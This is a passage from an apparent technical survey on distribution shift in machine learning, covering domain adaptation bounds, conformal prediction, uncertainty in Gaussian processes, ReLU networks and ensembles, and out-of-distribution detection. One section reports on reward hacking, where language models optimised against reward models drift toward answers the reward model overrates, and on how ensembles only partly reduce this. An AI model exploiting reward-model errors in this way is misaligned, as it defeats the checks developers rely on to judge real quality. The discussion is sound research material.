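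However, most of the examples the result requires can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect. If the simple family instead contains a perfect rule for the source, the user needs no target data. A rule with at most 1% error on the source then has at most 2% error on the target, because no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source.

Another approach is to assume that nearby inputs usually have similar labels. Ben-David gives a guarantee under this assumption for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest source example. But the part of the bound that depends on sample size shrinks slowly when there are many features. With ten features, halving it takes 2,048 times as many source examples. He lists which assumptions make sense in practice as an open question.

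### The price of caution

A user who can't tell which of two labellings is true might use prediction sets to try to be safe under both. A set that contains every label is never wrong, but useless. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that safety without target labels generally requires larger sets. They require the sets to cover each class separately at a chosen level, such as 90%, because good average coverage can hide a rare class that the sets nearly always miss.

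Their Proposition 2 uses a fixed error score, as in conformal prediction, but with a separate threshold for each class. It considers two regions of target inputs, A and B, and a class whose scores are clearly worse in A. Under one possible target distribution, the class occurs in B but not in A. Under the other, it occurs in both, so it needs a higher threshold. The target inputs are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses no target labels gives the same prediction sets. To cover every class under both distributions, the rule must include this class in its sets for inputs in A often enough to cover it under the second. Under the first, those inclusions are unnecessary and make the average set larger than it needs to be by at least some fixed amount β > 0.

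For example, suppose a third of the physicist's real collisions fall in each of three regions. Those in region B are known to be signal and those in region C background, but those in region A could be all signal or all background. To cover 90% of the signal in case A is signal, the sets must include "signal" for at least 60% of all collisions. They must likewise include "background" for at least 60% in case A is background. The average set must therefore contain at least 1.2 labels, however many unlabelled collisions the physicist collects. A physicist who knew whether A was signal or background would need only 0.9.

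Han and colleagues stress that the proposition applies to unrestricted shifts. Assuming covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the joint density ratio narrows the set of possible target distributions, and a rule that uses no target labels may then have a guarantee. They propose a target audit for users who can't defend such an assumption.

### Are real shifts kinder than the worst case?

All of these proofs use target labels chosen to make the user fail, and there is no reason to expect real shifts to produce such labels. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that adaptation to new domains clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. Garg and colleagues followed their impossibility result with an estimator that predicted accuracy well on many image and text benchmarks. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object that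 worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases.

Dong and colleagues replace the worst case with an average. They assume a probability distribution π over problems, each consisting of a source input distribution, a target input distribution and a labelling rule that both settings share. The learner knows π and updates it on the data. The learner then does best by giving each target input its most probable label, and the remaining uncertainty about the labels sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

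In the alternating-points example, the expected error depends heavily on π. Suppose the target points either all have label 0 or all have label 1. If π gives each possibility a probability of 50%, every classifier has an expected error of 50%. If π gives "all 0" a probability of 99%, predicting 0 has an expected error of 1%. But the observed data are equally likely under both labellings, so they can't change either probability. The low expected error comes entirely from the learner's prior belief, and if the labels are in fact all 1, the actual error is 100%.

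Experiments on real shifts don't suggest that shifts are reliably benign either. Han and colleagues compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, both set on source data to aim for 90% coverage. When they moved an image classifier from clip art to photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst-covered class from 19% to 86%. From sketches to photographs, coverage of the worst class rose from 46% to 62%, but average coverage in the worst-covered tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the prediction sets grew from about 5 labels to 14. In a test on recognising human actions with a different sensor, both methods covered only about half of all cases and almost none of the worst class. Han and colleagues found that the source thresholds alone didn't determine beforehand which of these outcomes would occur. They acknowledge that these few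 mixed results are consistent with their theory but don't prove it.

Most shifts may well be benign, but a user who relies on this is making an assumption that the source data and target inputs can't confirm. They can sometimes refute a specific version of that assumption. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes, so in the two-class example, target inputs clustered around x = 5 would rule out label shift. But inputs that fit the mixture don't establish label shift, because covariate shift explains them equally well. No distribution of target inputs within the source support can refute covariate shift.

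In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey concludes that it would usually be negligent to roll out a model without first checking it in its real environment. He makes an exception for one-off predictions such as election forecasts, where the labels arrive too late to help.

David Corfield, a philosopher writing in the same book, treats dataset shift as part of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies extending a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. He discusses a puzzle by Nelson Goodman in which a thing is "grue" if someone first observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first observed after the date would be green under one description and blue under the other.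 The two descriptions are like the two labellings in Ben-David and colleagues' proof, which agree on all the source data and disagree on all the target data.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is established in the language because past predictions that used it succeeded. Corfield puts more weight on background knowledge, such as the mineralogy and optics that make it implausible for an emerald's colour to depend on when someone first sees it. He contrasts emeralds with leaves. Every leaf that someone observes from May to July may be green, just as every observed emerald is. A person who expects the leaves to have changed colour by November is relying on knowledge of trees that isn't in those observations.

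## Do a model's own uncertainty estimates grow outside its domain?

Many models return an error bar or a probability with each prediction. Some error bars widen as the inputs move away from the training data. How far they widen depends on assumptions the designer made beforehand, such as how smooth the unknown relation is, and there are no data in the new region to check those assumptions.

### Gaussian processes

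A Gaussian process makes this dependence easy to see because its error bars have an exact formula. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′ before any data arrive. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length-scale. Values at inputs much closer together than ℓ are nearly equal, and values several length-scales apart are nearly independent. With this kernel, the function has variance 1 at every input before training.

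Suppose the only data point is an outcome y at x₁, equal to the function's value there plus noise of variance σ². The user wants to predict f, the function's value at another input x. Write ρ for k(x, x₁). Then f has variance 1, y has variance 1 + σ², and their covariance is ρ. Predicting f as b times y gives a mean squared error of 1 − 2bρ + b²(1 + σ²). This is smallest when b = ρ/(1 + σ²), which leaves

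Var(f | y) = 1 − ρ²/(1 + σ²).

The remaining error, f − by, is uncorrelated with y, and for jointly normal variables this makes it independent of y. So the variance is the same whatever y turned out to be. The general formula, which Haußmann and colleagues give, has the same form:

Var(f | data) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ.

Here K contains the covariances between the training inputs, and kₓ contains those between x and each training input. The outcomes affect the prediction but do not appear in the variance.

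Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and a new input is at distance 2 from the data point. If the length-scale ℓ is 1, ρ is about 0.135 and the variance at the new input is 0.98, almost as large as before training. If ℓ is 3, ρ is about 0.80 and the variance is 0.37. The user can't determine the right length-scale from a single data point, so the error bar comes from the length-scale they assume.

With more data, users normally choose the length-scale that best fits the source outcomes, so those outcomes indirectly affect the variance. But a function can be smooth where the source data lie and rough elsewhere. The variance also can't exceed its value before training, so the prior caps the error bar, however far away the new input is.

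If its kernel settings are fixed, a Gaussian process can't reflect concept shift in its variance, even when it is given target labels. Suppose a source case has the outcome 0, and the user adds a target case at the same input with the outcome 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, that difference is far too large to be noise. Yet the variance at that input falls from 0.0099 to 0.0050, because there are now two data points there. The prediction is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so it is about seven standard deviations from both outcomes. Refitting the noise variance would give a much larger value, but the user would need the target labels to do that.

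### Error bars that widen too little, or not at all

An error bar can grow with distance and still be far too small. In the earlier sine example, a straight line fitted to inputs between 0 and 0.5 predicted about 2.89 at x = 3, where the true value is 0.14. Now suppose that the user has 100 evenly spaced labels with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, and takes a Bayesian approach, which keeps every line that is plausible given the data instead of only the best one. If the user starts with no preference between lines, the standard deviation of the line's height at x is

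0.01 × √(1/100 + (x − 0.25)²/2.1).

The standard deviation rises from 0.001 in the middle of the data to 0.019 at x = 3, but the actual error there is more than 140 times as large. The calculation accounts for uncertainty about which line is right, but not for the possibility that the true relationship isn't a line.

The simplest conformal intervals don't grow outside the model's domain. They extend the same distance above and below every prediction, and errors on held-back source cases determine that distance. For the straight line, a 90% interval has a half-width of about 0.02, so the interval at x = 3 runs from about 2.87 to 2.91. Other versions scale the width by the model's own estimate of its error, so they extrapolate only as well as that estimate does. Haußmann and colleagues state that conformal intervals do not control extrapolation outside the support of the held-back data. Corrected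 versions exist for some shifts, but they need further information or assumptions about the target.

### Why ReLU networks stay confident

In classification, confidence can even increase with distance from the training data. Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. If an input moves away from the data in a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class's score changes linearly, and so does the difference between any two scores.

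The network's last step, the softmax function, converts scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the scores. If d = 2, the probability is 88%. For an input five times as far out, d = 10 (ignoring any constant term) and the probability rises to 99.995%, although the network has learned nothing about the new input that would justify the increase.

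In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction away from the data, as long as no two classes have identical weights in any region where the network is linear. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a classifier, only delays this rise, because it divides all scores by a constant and the divided scores still move apart without limit. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Every bump fades with distance, so the class probabilities become equal far from the data.

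The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues instead trained image networks to have low confidence on noise, including worst-case images within a small distance of each noise sample. Confidence also fell on images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. As with Malinin and Gales's method, the designer has to choose which inputs count as unfamiliar.

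*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) extends the argument to methods that combine several networks, such as deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and compares the results. Ulmer and Cinà prove that four common uncertainty measures all settle at fixed values as one input feature increases without limit. The proof assumes that every class's score keeps responding to every feature in the final region.

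This happens because each network settles on a fixed prediction, so their disagreement stops changing too. Suppose an ensemble has ten members, each almost certain of one class far from the data. If all ten choose the same class, the ensemble is also almost certain. If seven choose one class and three the other, the average prediction stays at about 70% to 30%, however much further the input moves. In plots of a small two-class dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended areas where the uncertainty stayed constant. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble trained to make its members differ.

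Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods can't reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs. The theorem alone doesn't establish that, because a score can settle at a high value as well as a low one. But it does mean that users can't rely on distance from the training data to produce a high score. Whether the ensemble's uncertainty is high in a given direction depends on how its members happen to extrapolate.

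Ensembles that predict a number instead of a class don't have this ceiling. Far from the data, each ReLU network's predictions follow a straight line, and if the slopes differ, the spread between the networks grows in proportion to distance. The spread can still understate the error, because the true relation may curve away from all the lines.

### What a Bayesian treatment changes

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of all the networks that remain plausible after training. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a normal approximation to this distribution prevents confidence from rising towards 100%, even if the approximation covers only the last layer's weights.

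Suppose the score difference between two classes at distance r is s × r, where the slope s is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. As r grows, the probability that a single network with slope 2 assigns to the first class approaches 100%. A Bayesian average also includes networks with negative slopes, which favor the other class, so its probability for the first class approaches the probability that s is positive. That is 97.7%, or 69% if the standard deviation is 4. Averaging therefore keeps the confidence below 100%, but the level again depends on the prior and the approximation, and 97.7% is still high for an input unlike anything in the training data.

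The same researchers address this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the variance of the output grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. They add a Gaussian process, equivalent to infinitely many additional ReLU units, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, so the class probabilities become equal far away. A user can add the process to a trained network with little extra computation and without affecting its predictions near the data.

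Equal probabilities are a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the new region, but they aren't necessarily correct. In the collision example, the physicist may have good theoretical reasons to expect signal and background to still look different just above the highest simulated energy, and a classifier that returned 50% there would ignore that knowledge. At ordinary inputs where p(y|x) has changed, the added variance is small, so the classifier can remain confident even when it is wrong.

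### What ensembles leave out

Disagreement within an ensemble is supposed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The usual method for classification takes the entropy of the average prediction as the total uncertainty, subtracts the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, and counts the remainder as epistemic. If two members both predict 50%, the total is 0.69 nats and none of it is epistemic. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the total is the same, but 0.37 nats are epistemic because the members disagree.

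An ensemble's epistemic estimate does not reflect errors that all its members share. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a synthetic regression example in which training and test data come from the same distribution. The true function oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and made systematic errors on the left, but its members agreed, so the epistemic estimate stayed low.

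The errors appeared in the aleatoric estimate instead. Each network learns a noise variance along with its prediction, and the expected value of that variance is the true noise variance plus the squared prediction error. For example, if the prediction is off by 0.3 in a region without noise, the network learns a noise variance of 0.09. A user who mistakes that variance for irreducible randomness has no reason to improve the model or collect more data.

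The ensemble also misses data variability, the change that a fresh dataset would bring. All its members train on the same data, so their spread reflects only training variability, and adding members doesn't change that. To measure the full variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 500 examples per dataset, the variance across all 200 networks averaged 0.013, while the deep ensemble's estimate was 0.004. The ensemble's average bias was 0.100, which squares to 0.010, more than twice the variance it estimated. The researchers found the same problems in data on New York taxi trips.

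Jiménez and colleagues state that all the methods they tested underestimate the full variation, and they recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. But their table of averages has two clear exceptions. The reference value is 0.013, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the distribution over weights, gave 0.378, and the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best weights, gave 0.487. They attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the function, but a user still can't count on the estimate being a lower bound.

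These experiments are more worrying because none of them involves a domain shift. A wrong extrapolation shared by all ensemble members is also a bias, and outside the source support there are no training errors to make the members disagree or to increase the noise variance.

### Two toy experiments

Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods on a one-dimensional regression problem: a Gaussian process, a neural network with conformal intervals, a Bayesian neural network, and a repulsive ensemble, whose training penalises members for resembling each other. They trained the methods on data from a finite interval and tested them on points inside and outside it. All four had close to the stated coverage inside the interval, but none did when the test included points outside it. The errors also became large and irregular relative to the stated standard deviations.

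The four methods fitted the training region about equally well, but their error bars differed visibly outside it, so good coverage on source data couldn't be used to predict which method would extrapolate best. The experiment also used only one function, which is too few to rank the methods, because a kernel that happened to suit that function would have done better. Haußmann and colleagues acknowledge that a well-chosen kernel can help with mild extrapolation, but say that no method gives reliable coverage when extrapolating without further assumptions.

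The second experiment uses two classes of points arranged in interlocking half-moons, with a square in the middle removed from the training data. It compares five versions of a small network. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
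|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| Repulsive ensemble of ten | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Bayesian network, simple approximation | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Bayesian network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.047 | 0.032 |

Averaging over plausible networks clearly helped. But the test points came from the half-moons themselves, so the scores mostly measure calibration near the data, not whether the Bayesian networks would stay calibrated far from it.

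The two Bayesian networks had almost the same scores but divided their uncertainty differently. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo distinguished uncertainty caused by overlapping classes from uncertainty caused by missing data. The simple approximation, which treats the weights as independent normal variables, classed the uncertainty in the empty square as aleatoric, even though it came from missing data. A user who relied on that label would wrongly conclude that more data from the square wouldn't help.

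### Distance-aware networks and larger tests

A neural network can give an input far from its training data nearly the same internal features as a training example, a problem called feature collapse. For example, a network that separates cats from dogs can discard whatever doesn't help with that task, and may then give an unfamiliar animal the same features as a cat. Distance-aware networks limit how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs, so that inputs far from the training data also have features far from those of the training examples. They can then estimate uncertainty in one run, instead of one for each member of an ensemble.

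Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether these estimates predict errors under a shift. One method, SNGP, replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Another, DDU, measures how rare an input's features are among the training features. The baselines were dropout, a deep ensemble, and the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax probabilities.

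For the first three tests, Postels and colleagues corrupted two sets of small photographs and one set of city street photographs in 15 ways, such as adding noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity. For the fourth, they trained networks on simulated driving scenes at midday, then lowered the sun until it was below the horizon and increased the rain. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

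| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | City streets | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Dropout and ensembles did best on the artificial corruptions. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only distance-aware method that consistently beats an ordinary network. But the benefit of the more elaborate methods nearly disappeared on simulated driving, the most realistic of the four shifts. SNGP scored very slightly below the ordinary network there, and the ensemble scored only 0.009 above it. On a second measure of the same kind, the ordinary network came first.

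DDU was worse than chance on the driving scenes, although methods of this type are good at recognising out-of-distribution inputs. Postels and colleagues suggest that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. For instance, a road at dusk may look unlike any in the training data and still be easy to label.

The score also measures only ranking. Halving every uncertainty estimate would leave it unchanged, so a high score doesn't show that the estimates grew enough, or at all, as the scenes got darker. It does show that a user could use the estimates to choose which predictions to check first.

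Ensembles owe their good reputation under shift largely to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. It found that recalibrating a trained classifier fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still describes deep ensembles as a strong baseline and reports that dropout often gives overconfident intervals in regions without training data. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also lists underestimated uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs among dropout's weaknesses.

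A method can rank its errors well and still underestimate their size, so that warning is consistent with dropout's good results in Postels and colleagues' tests. Differences between benchmarks make such results harder to compare. *probly* (2026) points out that each earlier benchmark uses a single way of representing uncertainty, and proposes a broader benchmark that also includes conformal prediction. Many results also concern ordinary test data. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), for example, an ensemble of three image classifiers raised accuracy on the standard ImageNet test from 80.67% to 82.19%. That is a good reason to use an ensemble, but it isn't evidence about the ensemble's error bars in a new domain.

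### When someone searches for high-scoring inputs

The problem is harder when someone selects inputs because the model gives them high scores than when the shift comes from rain or dusk, which don't depend on the model's errors. Developers of language models select this way with reward models, which learn from people's judgements to score answers. They train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. The harder developers optimise, the further the answers can move outside the reward model's domain of validity. If the reward model's uncertainty grew there, developers could lower the scores of uncertain answers or stop optimising.

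Ensembles are a natural candidate for this, but they work less well the more errors their members share. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers of equal quality, and a reward model scores each one with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score will be 2.5 too high. Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors reduces this to 1.1. But if 80% of the error variance is common to all five, averaging only reduces it to 2.3.

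Disagreement is not a warning sign in this example. The spread of the five scores for an answer is statistically independent of their average, so the members disagree no more about the winning answer than about the other 99. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would mostly remove answers on which the members' separate errors happened to differ.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both for training language models and for choosing among finished answers. When they optimised answers for one reward model, the scores from another model with the same training data didn't improve. The training data evidently didn't determine how to score the optimised answers, so different reward models scored them differently. An ensemble can use those differences, and ensembles did reduce reward hacking compared with single reward models.

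A reward model usually starts as a general language model, pretrained on large amounts of text before any training on people's judgements. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in the seed for the later training. This fits the example above, because members with separate pretraining have less in common.

Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several kinds that persisted because all the members made similar errors. So an ensemble's disagreement is informative about optimised answers, but low disagreement is weak evidence that a high score is right.

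Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and ensembles that need less share more of the network. In its survey of earlier work, *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design in which all members use the same network and differ only in a final linear layer. Another design gives each member its own small set of adjustments to the network's weights (LoRA), and it was more effective against reward hacking in a direct comparison.

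No choice of seeds or adjustments removes an error that comes from the ratings used in training. If the people who rated the training answers tended to prefer confident answers to correct ones, every ensemble member would learn that preference. The ratings are the source relation p(y|x), and the quality the developer wants is the target relation p̃(y|x). If every member estimated p(y|x) perfectly, they would all agree, but the difference between p(y|x) and p̃(y|x) would remain.

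## Can a detector that sees only inputs tell that the model is out of its domain?

Instead of relying on a model's error bars, a user can add an OOD detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The model can be right on an unusual input and wrong on an ordinary one, although users generally take an alarm to mean that its answer is unreliable.

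| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A common job description, coded under the same rules as in training | The same job description at an institute that gives it a different code |
| Unusual input | A handwritten digit after someone blacks out the corners of the image | A photograph of a dog, which a classifier of cars and trucks labels "truck" |

The digit example is from *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023). A simple network stayed close to 100% accurate on the altered images, probably because the digits sit in the middle of the image. The dog example is from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A small network was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

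The user needs to tell the table's columns apart, but a perfect detector of unusual inputs would only separate its rows. In the top row, no detector that sees only inputs can help, because the job description is the same in both cells. In the bottom row, the perfect detector would reject both the digit and the dog.

### How the main detectors work

The simplest detector uses softmax confidence, the probability that a classifier gives its top class, and treats low confidence as a sign of an OOD input. Variants use the entropy of the class probabilities or the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed.

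Other detectors use features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, the user computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c in the training data and the covariance matrix Σ of the features around those averages. An input with features z gets the score

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction scaled by how much the source features vary along it.

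Density models estimate p(x), the probability density of the source inputs, without needing a classifier, and flag inputs where it is low. Two-sample tests compare a batch of new inputs with a batch from the source, so they can detect a shift in the batch without identifying any single input as unusual.

Researchers usually evaluate detectors of single inputs by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random source input (0.5 is chance). Another measure is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of source inputs pass (lower is better).

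### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier measure the wrong thing, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. In one example of the resulting feature collapse, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but the features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

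Li and colleagues tested how much of the failure comes from the features themselves, using four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of three OOD datasets, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate source features from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. The oracle still made errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues attribute these errors to indistinguishable features and call them irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

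They attribute most of the remaining error to irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with variance 1 in the source, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. A detector that uses the squared distance along that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Summing the squared distances along all 100 features reduces the AUROC to about 0.67, because the other 99 add random variation.

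Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the OOD data to choose the most useful directions in feature space. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Two of the four classifiers were vision transformers (a type of image network), and for those two, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on the others, so a user can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

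Softmax confidence has a different weakness because it measures uncertainty about the label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one reasonable label. Classifiers were unsure about these photographs even though they came from the source, and the AUROC for telling them from images of unseen classes was only about 0.6. All the confidence-based methods were also close to chance on photographs of striped textures, which the networks classified confidently.

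When the softmax check passed 95% of source inputs, it also passed an average of 66.5% of OOD inputs across 14 models and three OOD datasets. It still caught about a third of the OOD inputs while rejecting one source input in 20, so it may be worthwhile as a filter that takes little compute. But a user can't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that an input is familiar.

### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

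Larger models do better. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside the 1,000, 77% of images passed the softmax check with a standard network (ResNet-50), compared with 56% with a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data (ViT-G/14 DINOv2). But even with the large model's features, the oracle had an error of over 5%, and the best practical detector performed well below the oracle. Combining feature distance with confidence helped on images of textures but not consistently elsewhere.

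Li and colleagues also reject ensembles and Bayesian methods as a solution. They argue that with unlimited source data, uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears, although OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting OOD inputs as the training set grew. The argument holds when source data determine every parameter, as they eventually do for a last layer with fixed features, but it doesn't hold for all models. In Young's hidden coin example, source data never determine the coin's value, and a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel keeps its full variance far from the data.

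Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give uncertain predictions on a chosen set of outside images, much as Malinin and Gales did. It improved the detection of most unseen classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside photographs that Li and colleagues used. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes that had a different style or quality, because the network had learned to be uncertain about images it could otherwise have classified.

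An explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

They conclude that developers should first decide whether they want the model to handle a shift or to detect it. If a hospital changes its scanner, the model should ideally give the same answers as before, so developers try to make its predictions insensitive to such changes. The less the predictions change, the less useful they are for detecting the new scanner.

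### Why low density doesn't identify unusual inputs

A density model avoids the problem of features learned for another task. But density depends on how the user chooses to write down the inputs. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of variable, then

p_z(z) = p_x(x) / |f′(x)|,

so density falls where f stretches the scale and rises where f compresses it.

Suppose a physicist measures collision energies that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so p(x) = e^(−x). Physicists often use the logarithm of energy instead. Since the derivative of ln x is 1/x, the density on the logarithmic scale is x·e^(−x).

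| Energy x | Density of x | Density of ln x | Ratio to a background with mean 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

The collision at 3 is the most unusual of the three on the energy scale, and the one at 0.1 is the least. On the logarithmic scale, the one at 0.1 is the most unusual, even though both densities are exactly right and describe the same collisions. If the physicist instead replaces each energy with the share of collisions that have lower energies, the density is 1 everywhere and no collision looks unusual.

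Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this can happen with nearly any distribution. If the density is positive on a convex region, some invertible change of variables gives each point any chosen density, as long as the chosen values vary continuously and stay above some positive number. With two or more variables, a change of variables can even swap the densities of any two points without altering the overall distribution. Transforming the data to a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't determine which points are unusual.

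They also give an example with ordinary pixel values. Nearly all pixels in an image are shades of black spread over a range of colours, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels. But the white pixels are concentrated in a tiny range of colours, so their density is as high as that of the black ones, and a density detector flags only the grey. (The published share of white pixels has a wrong exponent; the densities match if it is 1 in 1,001.)

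Some researchers instead test for typicality, meaning whether an input's log density is close to the average for the source. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the centre has the highest density, but samples almost always lie about 32 units away from it. A typicality test therefore flags the centre. The test still uses the density, so it also changes with the representation. Li and colleagues add that the centre looks typical if the test compares the average of the coordinates instead of the distance.

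A better density model can even be a worse detector. Li and colleagues consider source inputs from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1). The correct density model has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also assigns low density to low values. A model centred very far to the left fits the source badly but ranks inputs by how far right they are, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. When they fitted normal distributions to ImageNet features of real images, detection also improved as they made the fit worse.

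Le Lan and Dinh recommend the ratio of the source density to a background density, which describes how anomalies are distributed. A change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the last column of the table is the same for x and ln x. But the user has to supply the background, and a different background can give a different ranking. A user with unlabelled target inputs can use their distribution as the background, which makes the ratio 1/w(x). Without them, the background is a guess about what will go wrong. Anyone who models p(x|D), as Aldoma and colleagues propose, has to justify either a representation or a background before treating low values as a warning.

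### When can a detector learn from source data alone?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm trained only on source data can approach the best possible detection error for every pair of source and OOD distributions. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap.

For example, suppose source inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], and half of all test inputs are OOD. The OOD inputs are spread evenly over either the left half or the right half. In each case, the best rule rejects every input in the half that contains the OOD inputs, and its error is 25%. But the training data are identical in both cases, and any fixed rule has an average error of 50% across the two.

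Fang and colleagues show that removing the overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. With fully connected neural networks and no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find more favourable conditions, such as a finite number of possible source distributions, and say that detection is learnable for images whose classes and styles clearly differ from the source. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

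In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) answer this pessimism by pointing out that detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks. They suggest that real data have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. One such property is a gap of more than some distance τ between every OOD input and every possible source input. A detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples fill the source region.

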